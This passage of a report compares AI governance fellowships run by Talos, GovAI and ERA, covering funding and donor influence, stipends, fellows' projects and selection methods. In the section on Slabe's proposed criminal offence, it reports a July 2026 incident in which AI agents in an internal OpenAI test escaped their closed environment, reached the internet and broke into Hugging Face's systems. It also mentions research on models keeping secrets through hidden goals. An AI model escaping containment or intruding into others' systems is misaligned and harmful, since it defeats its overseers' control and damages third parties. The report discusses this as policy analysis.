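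The Centre for Future Generations' finances show how this might happen. It spent €7.28 million in 2025 but took in only €5.58 million, and it covered the difference from reserves, as planned. For 2026 it aims to find more donors and stay about the same size. That leaves few new posts for fellows, however good, unless somebody leaves, as Janků did.

### Donor influence on policy bodies

Officials use think tanks partly because they expect independent advice. A donor that pays for staff at a dozen of them can affect that advice without lobbying officials itself. This concern applies directly to Talos because Coefficient Giving has provided most of its budget.

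Talos recruits people with a deep interest in AI, teaches them a course that starts with the risks of advanced systems, and offers them to think tanks, which don't have to pay their salaries. A director with a small budget then finds it cheaper to work on those risks than on, say, biased hiring software, for which no one is offering free staff. After a few years, the think tanks may publish more about the donor's concerns, even if the donor never tells anyone what to write and every fellow and director acts in good faith.

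*AI Preparedness* is a useful test of donor influence, since a Talos fellow helped to write it. Two of the six policies presented as most urgent in its summary are directly about AI safety: funding for basic safety research, and research into making models harder to misuse. The paper also recommends that governments hire more AI experts, which would be good for Talos alumni. But it calls for the EU to simplify its digital rules, and even suggests raising the threshold of training compute above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. That change could exempt some models from the strictest duties, so a donor worried about AI catastrophes is unlikely to have dictated it.

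The mixture counts against the idea that the donor controls what fellows write. The donor could still gradually influence which subjects think tanks choose, but the Centre for Future Generations was already working on advanced AI, and had published its scenarios and its CERN for AI blueprint, before Talos placed Van Damme and the others there.

The amounts are also small for a host of this size. Three fellows for six months would cost Talos about €60,000 by its own estimate, less than 2% of the €3.9 million the centre spent on staff and contractors in 2025. The objection is stronger for a think tank with a handful of employees, where three fellows would make a much bigger difference.

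The centre refuses funding from political parties and from groups that exist to promote party interests, and it doesn't accept governments or companies as its primary funders. These rules don't cover philanthropic foundations, two of which provided its seed funding. Like Talos, it is now seeking a wider range of donors. Its clearest safeguard against hidden influence is openness about its connections. It named the three fellows when it announced them and wrote that Talos was paying for them, so readers can take the connection into account. The author list of *AI Preparedness* doesn't include this information about Marinello, though his staff profile does.

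Talos takes the question of who funds its fellows seriously, but mainly because it can make placements harder to arrange. In its November 2025 appeal, it told donors that government institutions and think tanks can be sensitive about who funds outside fellows. Some have legal or internal rules against accepting staff paid entirely by a single American donor. Talos said its narrow funding base was probably the "number one impediment" to arranging new kinds of high-impact placement. It was less sure how much the source of money mattered in general. It wrote that early evidence suggested it did, though not decisively for every role.

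This means that some European institutions already share the critics' concern and act on it. It also explains why none of the thirteen hosts Talos named is a ministry or an EU institution, although Talos says it places fellows in governments. The closest is OECD.AI. A year earlier, Conrad had asked for money to start a new set of placements, possibly in EU institutions.

Talos's solution is to find other donors. It sought €200,000 for government placements, enough for ten at its price of €20,000 each, and hoped raising the money would help it win larger grants from European foundations. It doesn't seem to have published how much it raised.

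The July 2026 grant from the Future of Life Institute would pay for five or six placements, but perhaps not the most sensitive ones, because the institute itself campaigns on AI policy. A European foundation with no position on AI regulation would answer that objection better, if Talos can find one willing to pay.

More donors would also not settle whether government placements are worth the effort. Talos thinks they plausibly achieve more than think tank placements, but says the answer is unclear.

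## GovAI's summer and winter fellowships in London

GovAI runs two rounds of its Seasonal Fellowships in London each year. Most fellows choose their own research question and spend about twelve weeks on it in GovAI's London office, whereas Talos fellows usually join a project that their host organisation has already designed. The next winter round runs from 18 January to 9 April 2027, and the summer round runs from 7 June to 27 August.

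### Three months at King's Cross

Fellows earn £12,000 for the three months, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. GovAI also contributes to their travel to London and provides a desk and weekday lunches. It expects them to work full-time and in person, though it sometimes makes exceptions for outstanding senior candidates.

GovAI accepts applications from anywhere in the world, whereas Talos prefers EU citizens. It can sponsor a three-month temporary work visa, but fellows who need one must spend part of the wait in the country where they apply. The visa covers only the fellowship, so they would presumably need another to work in London afterwards.

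GovAI pays fellows £4,000 a month, more than a junior Talos fellow can get from a placement budget of about €3,300. Fellows who move to London may spend much of the difference on rent, as GovAI doesn't list housing among its benefits.

As in Washington, fellows spend two weeks exploring the field and the other ten on their project. They have a supervisor and also meet every week with a research manager, who helps them finish the project and, often, change career. Each manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows, from recent graduates to senior government officials, according to GovAI's job advert *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*. If each meeting lasted an hour, a manager with 15 fellows would spend about two days a week in them.

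Alongside fellows' own projects, GovAI runs weekly seminars, workshops on research and policy skills, and question-and-answer sessions with outside experts. These are meant to give fellows a wider view of the field.

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in April 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* places both of that year's London cohorts in the new office, although the winter cohort started in January, before the move. The office also hosts public events, including one in November 2025 whose speakers included Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser. GovAI's fellows can meet people like this throughout their three months in London, whereas Talos fellows do so mainly during one week in Brussels.

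### From a research question to a published forecast

Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh used a winter fellowship to forecast how many AI models would fall under rules based on computing power. The AI Act sets the threshold for its strictest duties at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, used in training. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in one of its final acts, set a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers have been using four to five times more computing power each year, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. The AI Office, which has only a small evaluation unit, needs some idea of how many to expect.

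*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), co-authored by Sam Manning of GovAI, uses data on 296 models from the research group Epoch AI's public database of notable models. The data cover 2017 to 2023 and leave out 2024 because the records for that year were probably incomplete.

They then estimated how quickly the total computing power used for AI would grow. The database implied 6.3-fold growth a year, while a detailed outside analysis estimated 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of this computing power would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go into experiments and running finished models.

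To estimate the number of models from total training compute, they looked at how developers had divided their compute in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of the total, and those in the next band down about 9%. Earlier years followed a similar pattern, so they assumed it would continue. They also had to choose a share of each year's total for the largest model, since that sets the scale for all the others. In most years its share had been between 10% and 50%. They varied the uncertain values at random to produce a range of forecasts.

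| Training compute | Models available in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Over 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These totals depend heavily on the growth rate, and Kumar and Manning acknowledge that their weighting of the two estimates is subjective. The database also omits many less prominent models, which probably makes the median forecasts too low. But some of the models they counted, such as those released only in China, may never come under the AI Act. Companies that modify someone else's model might also have duties under the Act, which would raise the number.

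A fixed threshold catches more new models every year, whereas one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. An official writing a threshold could use that comparison even if the forecast of 165 turned out to be badly wrong.

The project suited a three-month fellowship because it had a narrow question and used data others had already collected. Kumar and Manning published the forecast on 24 April 2025. GovAI includes it in its annual report as work by "our researchers", so the fellowship adds to GovAI's research output as well as training people.

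Other fellows have chosen very different subjects. During the winter 2024 fellowship, Jamie Bernardi co-wrote a paper on how society can adapt to advanced AI, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*. He then went to IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), an American think tank with its own fellowship, to look for proposals on the same subject that governments could act on. He already had experience in the field, having co-founded BlueDot Impact, an education charity, and run its introductory course on AI safety.

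Hamish Low spent a summer at GovAI working on Britain's compute strategy and on AI sovereignty, or how far a country can avoid depending on others for AI. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists Low among that year's fellows. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes a former Foreign Office official who studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI during a GovAI winter fellowship. Before joining the Foreign Office, he built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at NASA.

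All three went from one fellowship to another. IAPS lists only the people it accepted, so these examples can't show how common that is. But even someone with years of experience doesn't always go straight from finishing a GovAI project to a permanent job. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes a similar mix of people, some extending earlier work and others trying a completely new field.

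### How GovAI chooses its fellows

Selection takes several months. For the winter 2027 round, GovAI planned work tests in August, interviews in September and final decisions in October, three months before the fellowship starts. The previous summer's round had a similar timetable, with work tests in January, interviews in February and decisions in March, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

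Applicants first submit a written application. GovAI looks for clear and even-handed research, useful expertise, good judgement about which projects are worth doing, and openness to feedback. It has no strict degree requirement, but expects the strongest candidates to have relevant graduate study or professional experience.

An application is a reasonable guide to what somebody has done, but less so to how well they write or think, now that anyone can ask a chatbot to polish the answers. The number of applications is also a problem. Spending just five minutes on each of 18,000 would take 1,500 hours, or about 40 weeks of full-time work for one person.

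GovAI then asks selected applicants to take an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes and determines who reaches the second round. In tests of this kind, people usually have to find the rule behind a sequence of shapes or symbols. The tests are easy to mark, and a candidate from an obscure university can do as well as one from Oxford. But a good score doesn't show whether someone understands how a ministry works or can finish a long paper. People applying to organise events or raise funds also take the test, although it is even less relevant to their work.

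In the second round, candidates do a paid work test from home. GovAI probably learns most about the quality of a candidate's work at this stage, because markers can compare several people's answers to the same task. The payment also makes it easier for candidates to spare the time. However, markers can't judge from a set task whether a candidate would choose a good question themselves, which is a large part of a research fellowship. GovAI doesn't say in its calls for applicants whether candidates may use AI tools in the test. If candidates do use them, markers may have trouble telling which reasoning is the candidate's own.

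The last round is a remote interview and reference checks. An interviewer can ask a candidate to defend an argument and see how they respond to a good objection. Referees can describe how the candidate behaved over months or years, which no test can measure. However, candidates usually suggest referees who will praise them.

The research managers who will coach the fellows also grade candidates, interview them and recommend whom GovAI should accept. They have a strong reason to choose carefully because they will meet the fellows every week. They may also prefer candidates who already talk and think like the people at GovAI, especially as GovAI asks for a serious interest in a career in the field.

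GovAI recently built its first full database of what alumni did after the programme, and plans to use it to improve selection. It could check, for example, whether fellows who scored high on the reasoning test went on to do better work. To learn whether it rejected people who would have done better than the fellows it chose, GovAI would also need to track some of the applicants it turned down.

### How many people apply and how many get in

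GovAI reported 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. It hosted 81 fellows in three cohorts that year, two in London and one in Washington. GovAI calculated this as a 125% increase in fellows, which implies that it hosted 36 in 2024.

But Ben Garfinkel's director's letter, at the front of the same report, gives the number of fellows as 74, not 81. Garfinkel was counting people in the "full-time" programme, so the other seven may have had part-time arrangements, though GovAI doesn't explain the difference. The higher number fits better with the rest of the report, in which GovAI planned to host around 100 fellows in 2026 and called this an increase of nearly 25%. An increase from 74 to 100 would be about 35%.

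GovAI's figure of 18,000 applications may include some for research and office jobs, since GovAI refers only to "our application numbers", though in a passage about the fellowships. The advert for a research manager gives a figure of nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 fellowship places. Most of the 18,000 were therefore probably for fellowships, which would make the acceptance rate roughly half a percent.

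In its summer 2025 advert *Hiring Specialist*, GovAI asks how to find "the top 30 candidates from 15,000 applications". Thirty would be about the size of a London cohort. But if one round had attracted 15,000 applications, the other two would have received only the remaining 3,000 between them. The 15,000 figure may be only a rough illustration, and GovAI used it again in a later advert, *Hiring Associate*.

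Applications and the fellowships they are for also don't always fall in the same year. People apply about six months before a fellowship starts, so the January 2025 cohort must have applied in 2024, and many of the people who applied in late 2025 were competing for places in 2026. Some people will have applied more than once, so the 18,000 applications came from fewer than 18,000 people.

GovAI hasn't explained why applications nearly doubled. The new Washington programme must have attracted some of them, and public interest in AI was growing. Chatbots had also made applications much easier to write, so the number of serious candidates may have grown more slowly than the total.

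### The growing American share

The first Washington cohort began in October 2025. For 2026, GovAI planned slightly larger cohorts in London and a larger one in Washington, which would run at the same time as the London summer fellowship. It doesn't seem to have published how many people took part in each cohort. Its advert for a research manager in Washington describes cohorts of about 20, which would leave around 80 places in London if GovAI reached its target of 100.

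Washington's share of GovAI's fellows will probably grow again in 2027, because GovAI now runs fellowships there twice a year and each city will have two cohorts. If each London cohort had 30 to 40 fellows, two Washington cohorts of 20 would make up between a third and two-fifths of the total. In 2025 the share was about a quarter at most, assuming the first Washington cohort had no more than 20 people.

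According to GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, each manager in Washington has about 10 fellows, compared with 10 to 15 in London. The routine is otherwise much the same, but the Washington fellowship concentrates on how the US political system makes AI policy, and it tries to involve both main parties.

GovAI has also expanded in America in other ways. In autumn 2026 it ran a free twelve-week evening course for American policy professionals, taking about five hours a week. An earlier remote course had 16 graduates in 2025, and 90% of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. GovAI also planned a new Washington office for 2026. It is already legally an American non-profit with a British subsidiary.

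London hasn't lost places so far, but most of GovAI's new types of programme are in Washington. This makes sense for an organisation that wants to influence the companies building the most advanced models, many of which are American. It also means that GovAI's total number of fellows is becoming a poorer guide to how many people it trains for work in Europe.

### The Applied Track

GovAI began a second kind of London fellowship in summer 2026, for people who want to work in AI governance without doing research. It had noticed growing demand for communications and operations staff, programme managers, and people who can deal with policymakers. Many candidates for these jobs have the right skills but know little about AI governance and have no obvious way to enter the field, according to GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*. Other organisations in the field also ask GovAI to recommend candidates.

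GovAI changed the design of the applied track soon after announcing it. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows were to choose their own project with a mentor's help, and applicants had to explain how it would prepare them for a non-research career. By the time GovAI advertised the following winter's round, it was proposing the projects together with partner organisations. The partners in summer 2026 included the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, FAR.AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

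Past projects of this kind include organising a series of events, planning an AI safety organisation's publicity, designing training for policymakers, building software to automate an organisation's internal work, and writing a series of memos on policies then under discussion. These projects can overlap with research, so GovAI advises anyone who wants to do policy research, or explain research to policymakers, to choose the Research Track. GovAI's researchers do their own policy engagement.

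The change probably makes the projects more useful, because an AI safety organisation knows what it needs from an events manager and a newcomer may not. It also lets the partner see a fellow's work before it next has a vacancy. In this respect the arrangement resembles a Talos placement, but the fellow has a desk at GovAI and doesn't join the partner's staff. Both tracks pay £12,000 and use the same selection stages.

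GovAI has since named Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy among the organisations that have submitted projects. Both also donate to GovAI, so a fellow could spend three months on a project for one of the fellowship's funders. That may be a good way to learn how grantmakers operate, but it means the funders benefit from the fellow's work as well as from the people the programme trains. The first Applied Track fellows finished on 28 August 2026, too recently to judge whether the track leads to the jobs that prompted its creation.

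### Research Scholars and secondments

GovAI also has a one-year post called Research Scholar, which is easy to confuse with the fellowships. Scholars are visiting staff who may work on several projects, advise policymakers or start something new. GovAI had 15 in 2025 and hoped for 18 to 20 in 2026. Despite the title, a Research Fellow at GovAI is an experienced researcher on a renewable two-year contract.

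Scholars have time for work that three-month fellows don't, such as a secondment (a temporary move to another organisation). GovAI has recently seconded staff to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and to the OECD, some of them part-time. The two at the OECD worked with its Strategic Foresight Unit. GovAI hasn't published how many went to the British department or how long they stayed.

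Talos's American funding has made government placements harder to arrange. These secondments went ahead although GovAI also takes money from Coefficient Giving, so American philanthropic money evidently doesn't rule out work inside a British ministry. GovAI does have other donors, and its longer record and existing contacts in government may have helped. The comparison would be more useful if GovAI had disclosed who paid the secondees' salaries.

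Scholars who left in 2025 went to the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft, among other places. Three former scholars stayed at GovAI as Research Fellows. A year as a scholar would be an obvious next step after the three-month fellowship, and about 40% of the fellowship's alumni don't have a longer-term AI governance job a year later. But there are fewer than 20 scholar posts for around 100 fellows a year, so most of them have to look elsewhere.

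## The ERA fellowship in Cambridge and how it chose its fellows

ERA pays its fellows £10,000 for ten weeks in Cambridge, the same weekly rate as GovAI. Both programmes' next rounds start on 18 January 2027, so anyone with offers from both will have to choose. ERA also covers visas, travel and meals during working hours, according to its *About the Fellowship*. Fellows find their own housing, though ERA says it took the cost into account when it set the stipend.

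The fellowship has three streams. Fellows in technical AI safety study how models behave and how people can keep control of them, and those in AI governance work on regulation, company policy and international cooperation. Technical AI governance lies between the two, and a fellow in that stream might study how a regulator could measure a developer's use of computing power, or check a company's claims about a model without having to trust the company. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a target of 30 to 35 fellows for winter 2027, usually with 8 to 12 in each stream. That is about the size of a GovAI cohort in London, but roughly a third of ERA's fellows will do technical safety research.

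Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager. The mentor is an outside expert on the fellow's subject, who has an hour-long call with them each week and advises on where to publish. The research manager works for ERA and helps keep the project on course. The manager also chooses the mentor, though fellows can suggest people. At the end of the fellowship, fellows present their research at a symposium and submit something written, such as a policy brief, a technical report or documented code.

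ERA offers its best fellows funded, full-time positions of six months or more to continue their research. It calls these fellows Research Scholars, the title GovAI uses for its one-year posts. ERA's FAQ, however, mentions only short extensions "in select cases", which may include more money. ERA doesn't seem to have published how many fellows get a position or an extension, so planning around either would be risky for applicants.

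According to Shiralkar's *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (2023), the 2023 fellowship lasted eight weeks and paid a salary equivalent to £31,200 a year. That comes to about £4,800, and fellows in Cambridge also got free accommodation. Today's fellows receive £400 a week more before tax but have to pay their own rent. The winter 2026 round still lasted eight weeks, according to the listing *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, but the summer round that followed lasted ten.

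### Who the fellows are

More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates, as Shiralkar (2022) reported in *Announcing ERA*. The summer 2026 cohort was much more experienced. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, of whom only three describe themselves as undergraduates. The governance stream included Yolanda Jinxin Ma, who had spent nearly a decade at the UN Development Programme; Anastasia Gnatenko, who had spent a decade at Google; and Miguel Guerrero, a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office. ERA now invites researchers "at any career stage" and formally requires only that they be at least 18.

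One of the 24 was Zoe Tzifa-Kratira, who had joined the Centre for Future Generations as a Talos fellow in October 2025. She was among the centre's three fellows that autumn and went on to ERA within months of the placement. There she tested whether advanced models can keep secrets, using goals hidden in their instructions. Mia Baker, who studied how British labour policy should respond to AI, was also a Talos fellow.

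### A proposed criminal offence for AI companies

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, spent the summer 2026 fellowship studying whether companies should face criminal charges when their AI systems cause serious harm. A relevant incident occurred that July, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got out of their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

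Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a person who did this would have committed several crimes, but that no existing offence clearly fits when an AI system does it. An AI system isn't a legal person, so a court can't convict it. American law can hold a company responsible for what its employees do, and English law for what its senior managers do, but both require a human being with a guilty mind.

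Slabe's solution adapts a 2023 British fraud law. Under that law, prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud to benefit it. The court then convicts the organisation unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In Slabe's version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the law, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using a model inside the company would count as deploying it, since otherwise the law would miss tests like OpenAI's. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

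Much of the article defends this design against two alternatives. Mihailis Diamantis would have courts treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, as if the system were an employee. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then have no bearing on its guilt, and that courts would still have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful behaviour. Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for damage however careful they had been. Slabe sympathises with this as a way to compensate victims, but thinks damages alone don't mark conduct as wrong. Slabe also thinks convicting companies on the same basis would go too far, because it would punish careful ones and deter useful work.

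The proposal depends heavily on what courts would accept as reasonable precautions, and Slabe doesn't specify any, so companies would have little idea in advance of how much testing or containment was enough. The defendant must also have both developed and deployed the system, so a bank that carelessly ran another company's model might escape prosecution. Slabe admits that offences of this kind rarely lead to convictions, but hopes the threat of prosecution would change how companies behave.

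The article came out on 28 August, two days after the OpenAI report it discusses. This was the eighth week of the fellowship, which ran from 6 July to 11 September, according to C2D3's *ERA*, a University of Cambridge listing. Slabe could work this quickly partly because of experience leading the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia. A new graduate would have struggled to produce the same article in eight weeks.

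### From every existential risk to AI

Nandini Shiralkar founded the fellowship during the pandemic while a student at Trinity College, Cambridge, according to the college's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). It began as a project of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which dates from April 2021. In December 2022 Shiralkar moved it to a new organisation, ERA, and CERI went back to being a student group. The new name was chosen partly because people kept confusing CERI with CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI.

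ERA has relied on the university's researchers, though it has never been a university department. Its most important link in its early years was with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival. The 2023 fellowship opened with a two-day workshop, and CSER's researchers gave six of the eight talks. They covered the history and ethics of the field, how to think about possible futures, and how to do a literature review. Others from the centre spoke later in the summer about climate change, nuclear weapons and whether to pause AI development.

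That range of subjects suited the fellows, whose work covered AI, biosecurity, climate change, nuclear war and a miscellaneous category. The next year ERA restricted the fellowship to AI (ERA, 2024). It still planned to work with CSER, as well as two Cambridge groups that specialise in AI: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Krueger AI Safety Lab.

When an EA Forum reader asked for the reasons, ERA gave two main ones. It said that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers, some in the same building as ERA, and that ERA's alumni in AI had done particularly well, with four of the six it had profiled continuing to work on AI safety.

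Former staff were not convinced. Moritz von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows, pointed out that they had been more experienced on average than the other fellows, that there had been more of them, and that AI jobs had multiplied in the meantime. Their success might therefore have had little to do with how well the subject suited a fellowship. The former research manager for climate change added that ERA had only had seven climate fellows, too few for a fair comparison. Fellows had also valued meeting people from other fields, which was unusually easy in Cambridge, while London might have been a better place for a fellowship in AI governance alone.

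The climate manager did see a better argument for the change, that AI safety had many more junior jobs than the other fields. This seems right. A short fellowship is of limited use if its alumni can't find work in the subject, although plentiful jobs also make it more likely that they would have found one without ERA. Applicants were already moving toward AI, which drew nearly half of the 2023 applications.

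ERA has since brought back biological risk as a subject. Its separate eight-week fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub covers biological risks that AI could make worse, according to ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*.

### How the 2023 fellows rated it

In a survey after the 2023 fellowship, fellows rated the knowledge they had gained 8.4 out of 10 on average and the improvement in their research skills 7.1. ERA thought the gap might be due to a shortage of training in research methods. It had tried to provide some, but a fellow working on the mathematics of AI agents needs different methods from one studying treaties, and a single workshop can't teach both. That problem should be smaller now that all fellows work on AI, though lawyers and engineers still use few of the same methods.

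Events scored 7.7. ERA had organised 34 events with outside speakers in eight weeks, often at short notice. One fellow gave them 9 for quality and 2 for organisation.

ERA had also planned to spend the later weeks introducing fellows to researchers and practitioners in their fields, but most of the networking events never happened. Many people were on holiday in August, and fellows wanted to spend the time finishing their projects. Fellows did meet some outsiders through mentors, speakers and visits to other organisations, and one considered a job at a speaker's institution as a result. Many fellows rated contact with one another among the most important parts of the programme. Shiralkar had told Trinity College that the main aim was to build a community of peers rather than to publish.

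For fellows who need a job after the fellowship, meeting employers may matter more than meeting other fellows. ERA has also run events better suited to meeting employers, including a policy event at the House of Lords, a networking event with a centre at RAND, and a two-day conference on technical AI governance in London.

The ratings are useful mainly for comparing parts of the programme with each other. Fellows were likely to rate generously because ERA had chosen, paid and housed them for a summer, and ERA itself suspected that they remembered the first and last events best. Fellows' sense of having learned a lot is also weaker evidence than an improvement in their work, which the survey didn't measure.

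### The 2023 selection round

ERA's 2023 round is the best documented of any at these four programmes. The main account, *Hiring Retrospective* (Delaney, 2023), is by the research manager for biosecurity and describes several mistakes that most organisations would have kept private.

ERA kept the application form open for 22 days and received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. AI governance was the most popular subject, with 167 applications, followed by technical AI safety with 127. More than half of the applications arrived in the last three days.

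Applicants sent a CV, which ERA gave little weight, and answered open-ended questions. Some questions were the same for everyone and covered motivation, reasoning and experience, while others tested knowledge of the applicant's chosen subject. ERA then invited 80 applicants, or 13%, to an interview of about half an hour with the research manager for their subject. Every candidate in a subject got the same interview questions, which made their answers easier to compare.

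To rank the candidates, ERA weighted their form and interview scores five to three, because the form was much longer. Someone with 80 out of 100 on the form and 60 in the interview would have scored 72.5 overall, slightly below someone with 70 and 80, who would have scored 73.75. Scores in different subjects weren't comparable, so staff used their judgement to decide how many places each subject should get.

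ERA had expected to take about 20 fellows, but it was impressed enough by the applications to take 31, some of them remotely because it couldn't host them all. The fellows made up 39% of the people it interviewed and nearly 6% of applicants (5% of applications). The cohort had 16 men, 13 women and two people in neither category, and 19 of the 31 came from the United States or Britain.

ERA sent offers quickly, 16 days after the deadline. Some unsuccessful applicants thought ERA had never replied, because spam filters had caught its rejection email, which was full of links to other opportunities.

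The length of the form was a more serious problem. ERA had asked people to spend no more than two hours on it, but the 17 fellows who replied to a later survey had spent an average of 6.8 hours, and one had spent 20. If every application had taken that long, the applicants, most of whom were rejected, would have spent about 4,300 hours in total, or more than two years of full-time work. The real total was probably lower, since successful applicants may have spent longer than most. If so, people who kept to the two-hour limit were competing against people who ignored it, and applicants with full-time jobs or children would have found it harder to ignore.

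ERA knew about the trade-off. A reader had complained about the form used the previous year, when 650 people applied for 24 places, and suggested a shorter first stage. Shiralkar replied that the long form helped applicants to explore the field and organise their thoughts. Von Knebel, who had been through the process, agreed that writing a proposal was worthwhile even without feedback. He and Shiralkar may be right about people who were already keen on research, but an applicant can get the same benefit if ERA asks for the proposal after a first sift.

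### How ERA selects fellows now

ERA still starts with short essay questions and still says they take about two hours. It now invites roughly the top 20% of applicants to an interview, a larger share than before. It then holds a second, shorter interview with its preferred candidates while contacting their referees. For winter 2027, it scheduled the first interviews for late September and the second for early October.

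The extra interview gives ERA another opinion on the strongest candidates. But ERA doesn't mention a work test, which GovAI uses at this stage. So it relies on essays for the largest cut, even though chatbots have made essays a weaker test.

ERA seems to have adopted only some of the advice in its retrospective. Delaney wanted each question to have its own marker, who would mark every applicant's answer to it. Different markers' standards would then affect all applicants equally, and a strong first answer couldn't make a marker more generous about the next one. Delaney thought this would mean waiting until after the deadline. For the latest round, ERA reviewed applications as they arrived, according to Reuben (2026), in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*. The organiser of another programme had pointed out in 2023 that the two methods are compatible, because a marker can stop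 and later resume the same question. ERA hasn't explained which method it uses.

Delaney had also suggested being clearer about who should apply, after ERA turned down several people in 2023 as over-qualified. ERA now says that anyone can apply.

### Why interview scores are hard to judge

Delaney noticed that people who did well on the form tended to do well in the interview, but the interviews still changed the ranking of candidates considerably. Delaney took this as a reason to keep the interviews, since they would be a waste of time if they only repeated the form's ranking.

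Joseph Lemien, who has worked in recruitment, replied that the comparison was misleading because of range restriction, which happens when a correlation covers only candidates who have already passed a test. These candidates have similar scores, so small differences and luck affect their ranking more.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten people apply, and an interviewer sees all of them:

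| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Interview score | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The scores agree closely, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. If the interviewer sees only the four people with the highest form scores, G to J, their interview scores are 9, 7, 10 and 8, and the correlation with their form scores is exactly zero. The interviewer would conclude that the form and the interview measure unrelated things, although the applicants have not changed.

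In larger groups the correlation usually shrinks but doesn't disappear. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread of form scores among those interviewed divided by the spread among all applicants, then the correlation among those interviewed is about *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). If form scores follow a bell curve and only the top 13% get an interview, as at ERA, *u* is about 0.43. A correlation of 0.6 among all applicants would then fall to about 0.3 among the 80 people ERA interviewed.

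Range restriction would also have changed the effect of ERA's five-to-three weighting. The 80 candidates' form scores were probably bunched near the top, while their interview scores varied more. If the two scores would have had the same spread among all applicants, the interview probably influenced the final order slightly more than the form did, despite its smaller weight.

Range restriction alone doesn't support Lemien's suggestion that ERA could perhaps do without interviews. ERA uses the interview to choose among people who have already done well on the form, and in the example the form can't predict which of those four will interview best. Whether the interview is worth keeping depends on whether the differences in how they interview are real or mostly luck. ERA could find out only by checking whether people who interviewed well went on to do better work.

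### Whether scores predict what people do later

A student group at Yale did that kind of check on a different sort of fellowship, a discussion programme about effective altruism. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside had noticed that some of the group's most committed members had only narrowly been accepted. They ranked the fellows in each of four cohorts from 2019 and 2020 by interview score, and then by how involved they became, from dropping out of the fellowship to becoming the group's president.

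The correlations between the two rankings were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, none statistically distinguishable from zero. McCurdy and Woodside concluded that their interview scores had not predicted what they were meant to, and that the group might have turned away people who would have become very involved. For the next round, they planned to accept everyone who met a basic standard, or guarantee them a later place if too many did.

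David Moss replied that range restriction might explain the result, since the group could compare only people it had admitted. Another commenter gave the example of the NBA, where height has little to do with players' pay, but a team would be making a mistake if it stopped considering height. The commenter suggested also measuring how involved the rejected applicants became.

McCurdy and Woodside accepted the general point but thought it mattered less in their case, because they usually admitted about 15 people and had interviewed only 22 for each of the two spring cohorts. They also argued that including rejected applicants wouldn't help much. They knew of only about three who had later become involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. Since the fellowship itself probably made people more committed, comparing fellows with rejected applicants would attribute some of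 the fellowship's effect to the interview scores.

They were right about the spring cohorts. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.5 among everyone interviewed would still be nearly 0.4 among the top two-thirds, well above the −0.23 and 0.01 they found. A better objection is that the cohorts were small. None had more than 17 fellows, and the 95% confidence interval for each of the four results included correlations as high as 0.5, so the study can't establish whether the interviews were fairly useful or entirely useless.

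It also measured who became president of a student society, which takes enthusiasm and free time, whereas ERA needs to predict who will finish a piece of research. A closer comparison is MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety that takes about 120 people at a time. In its eighth cohort, applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in, but their scores had almost no correlation with their mentors' later ratings of their work, according to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. Range restriction could explain part of this, because mentors rated only the people who got in, but MATS still had reason to question how much the test added to its selection process.

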